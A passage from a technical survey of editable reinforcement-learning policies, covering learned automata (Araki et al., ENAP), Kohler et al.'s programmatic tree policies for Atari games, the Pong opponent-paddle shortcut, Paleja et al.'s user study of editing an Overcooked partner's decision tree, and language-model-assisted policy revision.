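The method can do this because it starts with much more information than the others. In the 2020 version, the researchers provide the propositions, their locations and a model of how the robot moves. People chose the propositions before training, so their meanings are clear, unlike those of the codes in the Atari machines.

Araki and colleagues defend this by pointing out that computer vision can recognise objects such as traffic lights, and that a separate network could learn this from much larger image collections. This defence is reasonable for objects, but it is harder to apply to a proposition like "the passenger is in a hurry", which has no location on a map.

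The propositions also limit which rules a person can write. Only one proposition can be true in each cell, and only the driving task has propositions that change over time. In the cabinet task, checking the lock, seeing that it is open and opening the door all happen in the same place, so the researchers had to give each step its own cell in an artificial part of the grid that represents a single point in the real world.

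The method needs a grid because the planner is a convolutional network, a restriction Araki and colleagues acknowledge in their talk notes. The largest grid in the experiments has 196 cells. Learning the automaton took between 1.4 hours and 7.5 days on a desktop with one graphics card, but editing it afterwards requires only replanning.

Someone who already knows the rules can write the automaton by hand instead of learning it. Araki and colleagues also tested this in the 2018 experiments, training only the rest of the network. The network succeeded in 99.76 percent of kitchen trials and 98.40 percent of driving trials, compared with 99.84 and 99.60 percent with a learned automaton. Learning the automaton is therefore most useful when a person can recognise and correct the rules but couldn't easily have written them down.

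Araki and colleagues compared their method only with an LSTM and with variations on the same planner. They did not edit an extracted Moore machine, a distilled tree or a differentiable tree for the lunchbox task. A fair comparison would also give those methods named propositions and a map, and it might show that much of the advantage comes from the propositions and the map rather than the automaton.

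### From grid moves to learned skills

*The Logical Options Framework* (2021) removes some of these restrictions. It replaces single moves on a grid with options, which are learned policies for reaching a subgoal, such as the place where the banana is. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains each option in the environment. Logical value iteration then chooses the next option instead of planning every step. For each starting point, the planner summarises an option with two numbers, one for the reward the robot collects on the way and one for where the robot ends up.

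An edit that reorders the subgoals should therefore need only a new choice of options. But the framework divides the propositions into subgoals, events and safety conditions, and the automaton contains only the first two, so a person can't edit it to change a safety rule, such as which areas to avoid. A person also has to supply the propositions, and the automaton is built from a given formula rather than from demonstrations.

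### Emergent Neural Automaton Policies

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, remove the need for given propositions. Their method, ENAP, learns the symbols, the automaton and the robot's movements from demonstrations that consist of camera images, arm positions and actions. It proceeds as follows:

1. An image encoder turns each observation into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm groups similar observations. Each cluster becomes an input symbol.
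2. A recurrent network summarises the symbols and actions so far in a vector. Training keeps this vector similar while the symbol stays the same and changes it when the symbol changes.
3. A modified version of L*, the algorithm that Weiss and colleagues used to question a network, builds the automaton. Nobody can answer its questions here, so it looks up what happened after similar histories in the demonstrations. A history that isn't similar enough to any known state becomes a new state.
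4. The method compares the automaton with test demonstrations. If no path through the automaton explains the recorded actions, it adds the histories that led to the failure as further states and repeats step 3.
5. It merges some neighbouring states that belong to the same stable phase of the task.

The result is a probabilistic Mealy machine. In a Mealy machine, unlike a Moore machine, the output depends on the current input as well as the state. For each state q and symbol, the machine stores the average action from the demonstrations, a_base. A second network then corrects it:

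action = a_base + π(q, features, a_base)

The correction is needed because an average action is too crude for tasks like inserting a peg into a hole. When the encoder does not come from an existing policy, the method alternates between rebuilding the automaton and training both the encoder and the correction network.

Pan and colleagues compared ENAP with several large robot policies, including vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions into movements. The table gives the success rates of ENAP and the best competing method they tested on each task.

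| Task | ENAP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg (simulation) | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Stacking two cubes (simulation) | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulation) | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Five steps that depend on one another (simulation) | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Stacking Lego bricks (real robot) | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Sorting cans into bowls (real robot) | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Moving a clothes hanger (real robot) | 94.1% | 64.7% |

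For the two five-step tasks, ENAP built its automaton from the internal features of FLOWER, an existing policy with 947 million parameters. ENAP performed better than FLOWER with only 571 million parameters. The percentages for the real robot are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 trials per task, so those differences are less certain than they look. Even so, using an automaton doesn't have to reduce performance, and it can be learned from about 25 demonstrations per task on a real robot.

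Pan and colleagues present the automaton as interpretable, but they never edit it. An editor would first have to find out what its symbols mean. After training, a GPT language model generated the labels in the published diagrams, such as "Hold", from typical images of each cluster, so they describe examples of a cluster but don't define its boundaries. When the researchers gave the Lego task six starting positions, the automaton grouped them into three branches, partly because positions along the camera's line of sight look alike. Changing the action for one starting position could therefore easily change it for another.

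The automaton does influence the robot, since its stored action is part of every movement. But the correction network learned to imitate the old behaviour. If a person changes a stored action, the network might compensate for the change or add a correction that doesn't suit the new action.

Deleting a branch could also fail to have the intended effect. Pan and colleagues explain that where the automaton branches in the Lego task, the correction network in effect selects the path. The network moves the arm based on the image, and the automaton then follows the branch that matches the next observation. If someone removed one branch, the network could still move the arm along that path, and the automaton would have no suitable state for the next observation.

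ENAP can't solve these problems by replanning because it has no planner. Each stored action is an average of what demonstrators did at that point in the old task. If a person redirects a transition so that the robot sorts the blue can before the red one, nothing computes how to get from the robot's new position to the blue can.

Adding a state is harder still. Suppose the automaton has a loop that lets the robot keep retrying when a Lego brick doesn't fit, and the owner wants the robot to stop after three attempts. The automaton would need separate states for the first, second and third attempts. The correction network's input includes a learned code for the current state, and the new states have no codes. The owner could copy the existing state's code, but the network hasn't been trained to stop, so they would have to write the stop action by hand or collect new demonstrations.

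## Kohler et al.: tree policies written as programs to be edited

Araki and colleagues' planner recomputes every action after an edit. A decision tree has no planner, so a person who edits one has to change the actions directly. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) try to make this practical in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, INTERPRETER, distils a neural network into a small decision tree, as VIPER does, and then writes the tree as a short Python program. Unlike the four lines of work that Araki and colleagues criticised, INTERPRETER is meant to produce policies that people can edit.

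### From game objects to a program

For Atari games, INTERPRETER's trees use a list of objects instead of pixels. A tool called OCAtari reads the game's memory and supplies named positions, such as Ball.x and Player.y. The teacher is a neural network trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The method then works as follows:

1. Drop every input that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54.
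2. Add the difference between each pair of remaining inputs as a further input.
3. Fit ten trees in turn with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, collecting 10,000 steps of play for each, and keep the tree with the highest return.
4. Turn each test into an if-statement and merge branches that lead to the same action.

The second step makes the trees much smaller. In Pong, it matters whether the paddle is above or below the ball, which a single test of Player.y − Ball.y can establish. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it has to approximate this comparison with many tests. If the ball and paddle could each be at ten heights, the tree would need at least 18 tests.

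The first step keeps the second one manageable. The 54 inputs in Seaquest form 1,431 pairs, but 172 inputs would form 14,706. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory when they skipped the first step in games with many objects.

### Program sizes and scores

Programs with 16 nodes (about seven tests and eight actions) did better than their teachers on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Tennis was the clearest failure. In robot simulations, the programs matched their teachers on the half-cheetah and a swimming robot but couldn't control a walking or hopping one.

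Kohler and colleagues also ran their method with ordinary single-input tests, as in VIPER's trees. On the Atari games, none of these trees came close to the teacher at the sizes they tried. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree won every point. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues publish scores 15.5, but it has six if-statements, which a person can read in a minute. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because they used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the agent's last action.

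Weighting important states, as VIPER does, made no clear difference to these programs, although it had made Bastani and colleagues' Pong trees much smaller. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the reason could be the new tests, the limit on leaves or poorly estimated Q-values.

A policy that matches its teacher will play badly if the teacher does. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), a PPO network trained for 20 million frames scored only 837 on Seaquest, where people score about 20,000.

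### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues had also discovered the fault that Kohler and colleagues later edited out of their Pong program: an agent can win while hardly using the ball's position.

Delfosse and colleagues' agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three stages. The first stage lists objects and their properties. The second applies functions that people selected in advance, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. In the third, a decision tree uses the results to choose the action. Delfosse and colleagues obtain this tree by training a small network and distilling it with VIPER. They call the first two stages concept bottlenecks because the tree receives only these named quantities from the screen.

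When they followed the tree's path for one Pong position, they found that the action depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

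To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the pixel-based networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they were playing sensibly. The maps showed which objects mattered but not how the networks used them.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured the same weakness in six pixel-based agents. They used a variation called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Five of the six agents went from winning, with scores between 5 and 20, to losing, with scores between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. The researchers also had human volunteers play 15 Atari games and a variation of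 each, and the volunteers did better on the variation in 13 of the games.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new SCoBot scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. This method edits the inputs, and training then adjusts all the rules. It also guarantees that no test in the tree uses the opponent's position.

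Removing inputs can also lower a policy's score. In Boxing, a SCoBot with all its inputs scored 97.1, while one without the inputs that Delfosse and colleagues considered unimportant scored 69.0.

Kohler et al. changed the reward in some games, which can also have unintended effects. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the agent's score rose from about −23,000 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for people.

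### Three changes to the programs

Kohler and colleagues changed the programs for three games, as the table shows.

| Game | Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | The submarine doesn't bring the divers it has collected to the surface | A new first rule: go up if diver_0.x is above 0 | It saves at least one diver in 18.6% of cases | 98.5% |
| Pong | One of the six if-statements uses the opponent's height | Ball.y in place of Enemy.y | Good score on ordinary Pong, but a drop on LazyEnemy | Similar score on ordinary Pong and no drop on LazyEnemy |
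| Tennis | No single program matches the teacher | Two new 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and a test that chooses between them | Below the teacher | Better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes |

The Seaquest fault comes from the reward. The game's manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for each diver saved. The teacher therefore learned to fight sharks, and the program copied that behavior. The new rule is at the top of the program, like the node that Bastani and colleagues added to their toy Pong tree.

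While the rule applies, the submarine goes straight up without firing or dodging, whatever is above it. The 98.5 percent figure doesn't reflect this drawback. A player who wants both divers and points would need further rules.

The Tennis program shows that people can combine programs by hand when they understand how a task divides into parts. It is not an edit in the sense used so far, because both halves come from new distillations.

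Only the Pong edit was tested on an altered version of the game. It required no retraining, unlike Delfosse and colleagues' correction. The table paraphrases the program, which helps explain why the edit worked. The agent's paddle is on the right, and positions are rescaled to be near zero in the middle of the screen.

| Where the agent's paddle is | Where the ball is | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the ball | Near the opponent's edge | Up |
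| Well above the ball | Anywhere else | Down if the paddle is very far above the ball, otherwise stay |
| Anywhere else | Roughly in the opponent's half | Down if Enemy.y is at most 0.25, otherwise up |
| Anywhere else | Roughly in the agent's half | Up if the paddle isn't too far above the ball and the ball is far enough to the right for its height, otherwise stay |

Vertical positions in Atari games increase towards the bottom of the screen, so with Ball.y in place of Enemy.y, the third rule moves the paddle down when the ball is high and up when it is low. The rule applies while the ball is still far away, and it may position the paddle for where the ball will arrive after a bounce. Even a careful editor might think the rule is wrong and swap the two actions.

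Kohler and colleagues could make this edit without knowing why the rule works. In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at almost the same height, so the old and new tests nearly always give the same result. The edit changes the agent's behaviour only when the two heights differ, as in LazyEnemy. The other five if-statements still work because the agent visits much the same states as before. Few edits are this safe; swapping the two actions, for example, would send the paddle to new places, where the remaining rules might not work.

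### Readable names in unreadable tests

All three changes depend on named inputs. The symbols in Koul and colleagues' Pong machine have no names, so nobody could have replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y there.

Named inputs don't always make a test meaningful. The method subtracts every input from every other, including unrelated ones. Kohler and colleagues argue that these differences remain easy to understand because they represent distances along one axis. This is true of Player.y − Ball.y, but three of the comparisons in the published Seaquest program mix horizontal and vertical positions. One subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. A person knows what both numbers represent but can't predict what a different threshold would do.

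Kohler and colleagues' farming example has the same problem. They distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after planting, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The resulting program chose the same amounts as the expert, but none of its tests uses the number of days alone. Two tests subtract the days since planting from a nitrogen measurement, and others subtract the weight of the grain or the plants' total mass. An editor who wanted to delay the second dose by a week would find the expert's schedule far easier to change than the program.

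The diver rule is also less clear than it looks. It tests the horizontal position of an object called diver_0, and a reader has to guess that a value above zero means a diver is on board.

### Are distilled trees hard to edit after all?

The claim that distilled policies are difficult to manipulate does not hold for all distilled trees. The Seaquest and Pong programs were both distilled from neural teachers, and changing one or two lines in each had the intended effect.

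It could still be right about most of them. The programs were tiny, and each fault could be fixed with one rule, but Marton and colleagues' wall-following agent could not be fixed that way. The 64-node programs that performed best on many Atari games would also take longer to check than the six if-statements for Pong.

The people who made the edits were unusually well prepared. Delfosse co-led both the paper on the discovery of the Pong fault and the paper on editing it out. Kohler and colleagues report no failed attempts, so the method's success rate is unknown.

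Kohler et al. asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, including how easily they could correct each one. The program received the highest ratings. But the questionnaire told participants that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and none of them edited a policy. In a study by Paleja and colleagues, by contrast, participants edited the policy of a game partner. The program was also far shorter than the SCoBots' rule list, which contained dozens of conditions, so the ratings may largely reflect length.

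Outside Atari, programs usually can't read the exact position of every object from memory. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poorer detector that missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents trained with it played about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the test doesn't show how well a hand-edited tree would work with the same errors. A rule like "go up if a diver is on board" might switch on and off if the detector sometimes missed the diver.

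A detector can also leave out something that matters. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't use the oxygen level in Seaquest if the list of objects doesn't include it, and an editor couldn't write a rule about it either. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze walls often count as background. The list of objects therefore limits an editor just as the propositions do in Araki and colleagues' automata.

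### Measuring readability

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Kohler and colleagues (2024) used the time a computer needs to choose an action. Their Python programs took 79 microseconds on average, compared with 236 for the corresponding trees in a standard software library and 466 for neural networks. The weakness of this measure is that translating a tree into Python makes it three times as fast without changing its tests.

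Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, wrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python operations before measuring it. They used the program's running time as a stand-in for the effort of working out one action, and its length as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy. They distilled about 40,000 policies as linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, and small neural networks.

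Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when readability was measured by running time, but a small network could do better than a tree when it was measured by length. No form was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance between score and readability on Pong, while a network did on Lunar Lander. No policy reached the researchers' target of 2,000 points on Seaquest, which has 180 inputs in this version. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

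*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) instead uses one language model to describe a program in words and a second to rebuild the program from that description. The more closely the rebuilt program matches the original, the higher the original's readability score. Deliberately obscured programs scored lower, as expected.

These measures concern how easy a program is to read, but an editor also needs to predict the effect of a change. The Pong program is short and quick to run whether or not its third rule has the right actions. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a similar rule for factory scheduling, which adds up five weighted measurements and compares the total with zero. A reader can see whether each measurement counts for or against an action, but would find it much harder to predict which decisions would change if one weight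 were halved.

Studies with people also tend to test how well they can read a policy. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants look at a decision tree and positions from Ms. Pac-Man and work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers record their accuracy, speed and trust in the tree. In a comparable study of editing, participants could predict how changing a threshold would affect a whole game. Ringer and Tokic call for user studies of which measures of tree size match what people understand.

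### Language models as editors

Language models can now write and revise policies of this kind. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a person outlines a Python program for an Atari game, with a short description of what each function should do. The program receives named objects from OCAtari, as INTERPRETER's programs do. A language model then repeatedly revises the code, using a record of play and written feedback. Feedback based only on reward often stopped producing improvements, so the researchers made the advice depend on how well the program was doing.

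A language model can rewrite several rules at once, which might fix old rules that no longer fit a new one, but it can also change rules that a person wanted to keep. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model receives the three best programs so far, with explanations, and must write a new one that doesn't duplicate the old code. This repeats until the new program wins more than 60 percent of its games against earlier opponents. A rule that someone added by hand would survive only if it helped to win or the model happened to keep it.

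Choosing good numbers is also difficult. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that earlier methods took numerical values directly from the language model, which often gave poor results. The paper adds a separate search that adjusts the numbers in each program. Someone editing a threshold by hand could use the same kind of search, provided the score it maximises reflects the purpose of the edit.

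The test conditions can also make it hard to notice that a revision is fragile. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) switches off the random repetition of actions in its eight Atari games because this made the revisions more stable. Danesh and colleagues found that a fixed list of actions can win such games, so a revised rule may work only for one exact sequence of events.

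In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model writes several control programs for a simulated robot, and experts watch videos of each before choosing one, because a program with a lower score can be closer to the movement they want. The diver rule in Seaquest needs the same kind of judgement. Keeping the rule doesn't improve the score, so a language model that revised the program only for points could remove it.

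## Paleja et al.: people changing the tree policy of a game partner

The researchers who edited the Pong and Seaquest programs already knew what was wrong with them. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) had ordinary players do the editing. Participants played a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner, changed the partner's decision tree between rounds, and then had to play with the changed partner.

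### The game

In Overcooked-AI, two players share a kitchen and have 200 time steps to cook and serve as many soups as they can. Both get the same score. Paleja and colleagues made the players move simultaneously, so the computer couldn't raise the score just by being faster.

Paleja et al. used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, who have to pass each other what they need. In Optional Collaboration, each player can cook alone, but a soup with both onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. With handwritten strategies, the team scores 306 there if both players cook alone and 408 if they share ingredients.

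Trained partners often can't follow a strategy that a person prefers. Paleja (2023), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, describes a game in which a human put ingredients on a counter for an existing neural partner to pick up. The partner froze for about 80 percent of the remaining time, and the human had no way to tell it what to do. The team scored 0 with this strategy and 40 when the human gave it up and worked separately.

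### From 256 leaves to two or three

The partner's tree has 13 inputs, all yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what each player is holding. Its outputs are tasks, such as "get an onion", which a route planner turns into moves. Each leaf contains a probability for every task, and the partner picks a task at random according to these probabilities. Paleja et al. found that trees with only one task per leaf performed worse.

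Paleja and colleagues trained the tree by reinforcement learning alongside a second policy that stood in for the human. As in the driving trees of 2022, the tests stayed crisp throughout training. Larger trees learned better, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and then removed every branch that no situation could reach. For example, if the first test checks whether a pot is ready, repeating that test on the "yes" branch can only give "yes" again, so the method removes the repeated test and its "no" branch.

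The shortened tree behaves exactly like the original. It has two leaves for Forced Coordination and three for Optional Collaboration, so only one or two of the original 255 tests affected its behavior. Minimizing an Atari machine can remove distinctions that an editor needs, but a person editing this tree can restore such distinctions by adding a test of another named fact.

With a tree this small, much of the partner's behavior is random. If one leaf gives equal probabilities to "get an onion" and "put down what you're holding", half of the partner's choices there will be unsuitable, whether or not it is holding something. A participant could fix this by adding a test of whether the partner is holding something and giving each task its own leaf.

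The route planner makes such edits easier, because after a change from "get an onion" to "get a tomato" it finds the way to the tomatoes. The other leaves still have to fit the change, but the participant can also adapt, since they control the other player on the team.

### What participants could change

The editing interface let participants add or remove tests, choose which facts to test, and change the tasks in the leaves and their probabilities. The tree could grow to four levels of tests, or 16 leaves, and they had no time limit. Because the starting tree was small, participants could easily replace all of it. The study therefore measures how well people can program a partner as much as how well they can correct a learned policy.

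Paleja and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32 and assigned ten to each of five groups.

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Tree | The participant changes the tree |
| Self-adjusting tree | Tree | The partner retrains for five minutes, and the participant sees the new tree |
| Visible tree | Tree | The participant looks at the tree, which stays the same |
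| Hidden tree | Tree | The participant waits |
| Neural partner | Neural network | The participant waits |

In each kitchen, all four tree groups started with the same tree. The self-adjusting partner fitted a model to the participant's recent play and trained a new tree by playing with that model, but kept the old tree if the new one did worse in simulation. The neural partner had trained with 96 simulated players of varying skill, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play.

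Each participant played four rounds in each kitchen and was told to aim for the highest score in the fourth. Participants in the editable group therefore had three chances to change the tree before that final round. The researchers recorded the scores and asked participants about their workload, the partner and how well the team worked together.

### How the teams scored

The main analysis uses each participant's best score from the four rounds. The table shows which differences between groups were statistically significant.

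| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Neural partner and editable tree | Neural better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Neural partner and self-adjusting tree | Neural better (p < 0.01) | Neural better (p < 0.001) |
| Neural partner and visible tree | Neural better (p < 0.01) | Neural better (p < 0.001) |
| Neural partner and hidden tree | Neural better (p < 0.05) | Neural better (p < 0.001) |
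| Editable tree and each of the other trees | No significant difference | Editable better (p < 0.05) |
| Visible tree and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Editing helped in only one of the two kitchens. In Optional Collaboration, teams with editable trees and teams with self-adjusting trees improved significantly between the first and fourth rounds (p < 0.01 for each). No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination, although several participants with an editable tree beat the neural group's highest score in the third and fourth rounds.

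A best-of-four score favours partners that change between rounds, because one good round is enough. The results for the fourth round alone are weaker. In Optional Collaboration, the editable tree was still significantly better than the visible tree, but not significantly better than the hidden or self-adjusting trees. The visible and hidden trees were the same policy, so the advantage of editing is less certain than the main analysis suggests.

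Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no measurable difference to the score, though small effects would be hard to detect with ten people per group. Paleja's thesis reports a similar result from Minecraft, a building game. In one study, 48 people watched a robot partner at work, and a display of its decision tree helped them predict what it would do next. In another, 30 people built a house with the robot. A short phrase describing the robot's current activity helped novices build faster, but the tree didn't. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, which Paleja attributes to the attention the explanations required. In Overcooked, people studied the tree between rounds, so distraction can't explain why seeing it didn't help.

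### Whether the edits did what people meant

Participants could change the tree, but they differed widely in how easy they found it. The interface's average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and some people rated it above 75 while others rated it below 35. Paleja et al. call it "cognitively challenging", even though the starting trees had at most two tests.

Skill seems to matter too. In Optional Collaboration, participants familiar with decision trees improved more between rounds (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last round. The analysis of final scores covers all five groups, including people who never saw a tree, so familiarity may partly reflect a general aptitude for such games. Paleja's thesis lists extroversion and gaming experience among the traits of people who created better partners, but the 2024 paper finds no significant effect of gaming experience on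 final scores. Most participants were engineering students, so people in general might find editing harder.

None of the study's measures shows whether an edit did what the participant intended. The team score is a poor substitute, because a participant might teach the partner to put onions on the counter and then fail to collect them in time. Another might make a mistake in the tree and still score well, because the partner chooses its tasks partly at random.

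In Forced Coordination, the editable group's scores fell after the first round and later rose, a pattern that is hard to interpret. Paleja and colleagues relate it to a theory of human teams in which performance drops while members are still working out their roles. But the first edits may also have made the partner worse, and later ones may have repaired the damage.

Recording what each edit was supposed to do would help to separate these explanations. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this for automated revisions of an Overcooked partner's tree. Each record gives the branch to be changed, its current behaviour and the expected effect. In one example, a branch always predicted that an empty-handed teammate would fetch an onion. The revised branch predicts that the teammate will fetch a dish if a soup is ready and no pot needs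 more onions. If people recorded the same information before each edit, researchers could compare the expected effect with what the partner then did.

Researchers could also test whether people can predict the behaviour of a model they have changed. *Editable XAI* (2026) includes a test of this kind, though for rules that explain an AI model rather than for a policy. Fourteen participants edited a rule by drag and drop, trying to make it more accurate while still understanding and agreeing with it. A second stage tested how well they understood a model trained with their rules.

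Paleja and colleagues suggest giving editors more help before the next round, for example by simulating the edited partner or checking its tree for logical inconsistencies. A simulation would show a participant, before the team wastes a round, that the partner never puts down its tomato.

### Why the neural partner did better

The neural partner was a stronger player from the start. With the simulated players used in training, it scored 403 in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, while the trees scored 315 and 171. Paleja and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to the difficulty of training good trees, and acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people work better with a partner they can't read. Testing that would require a tree and a network of equal skill.

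In Optional Collaboration, the editable tree and the neural partner no longer differed significantly, so editing may have made up for much of the tree's disadvantage. But with groups of ten, a sizeable difference could go undetected. Participants' ratings of the two partners didn't differ significantly either. No group came close to the 408 points of the handwritten cooperative strategy, so most participants with an editable tree hadn't turned it into a partner that shares ingredients well.

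People can also have some control over a partner they can't read. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) trains a partner so that people can adjust its behaviour explicitly, without editing rules. Training can prepare the partner for each setting, but people can adjust only what the researchers chose to make adjustable.

### Changing a policy through written instructions

Familiarity with decision trees would matter less if people could describe a change to the policy in ordinary language. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested this with a simulated racing car. Of the 34 participants, 29 had little or no experience developing AI.

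Half of the participants taught the car by driving it and giving written instructions, such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned the instructions into a small program with named quantities, and training adjusted the program's numbers to match the participant's driving. These participants could read an English summary of the program, watch the car drive, and add or remove instructions. The other half could only demonstrate, and their driving trained an ordinary neural network.

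On the training track, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, with average speed scores of 51.5 and 49.6. The instruction group needed fewer demonstrations, an average of 5,455 compared with 9,699 (p = 0.020). Each demonstration must be a single time step, which would make these averages about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving.

The instructions helped more when conditions changed. The instructed cars scored 8.1 points higher on ten new tracks, 8.5 points higher from difficult starting positions and 11.0 points higher when random errors disturbed the controls. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests (p between 0.03 and 0.05). Participants who wrote instructions didn't rate the system as less usable. They took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, but this difference wasn't significant.

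Zhu and colleagues excluded one more person, whose car did worse than a car that always steers left. Excluding outliers is standard, but a tool for untrained users should also be judged by how often it fails completely.

The study provides some evidence that changes matched people's intentions. One participant read in the summary that the program used a quantity called "border" to detect sharp corners. They asked the car to accelerate to maximum speed wherever border was below 0.4, and the new program contained exactly that condition. But this is a selected example, and Zhu and colleagues didn't check every instruction this way. Participants' cars did better on new tracks than the other group's cars, but their expectations for that performance weren't significantly higher than the other group's.

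An instruction is less precise than an edit to a single rule. After each new instruction, the language model rewrites the whole program from the full list of instructions, and training resets all of its numbers. A request about corners could therefore change how the car steers on a straight road. The numbers also come entirely from the participant's driving, so if someone writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the car learns that their slow speed is fast.
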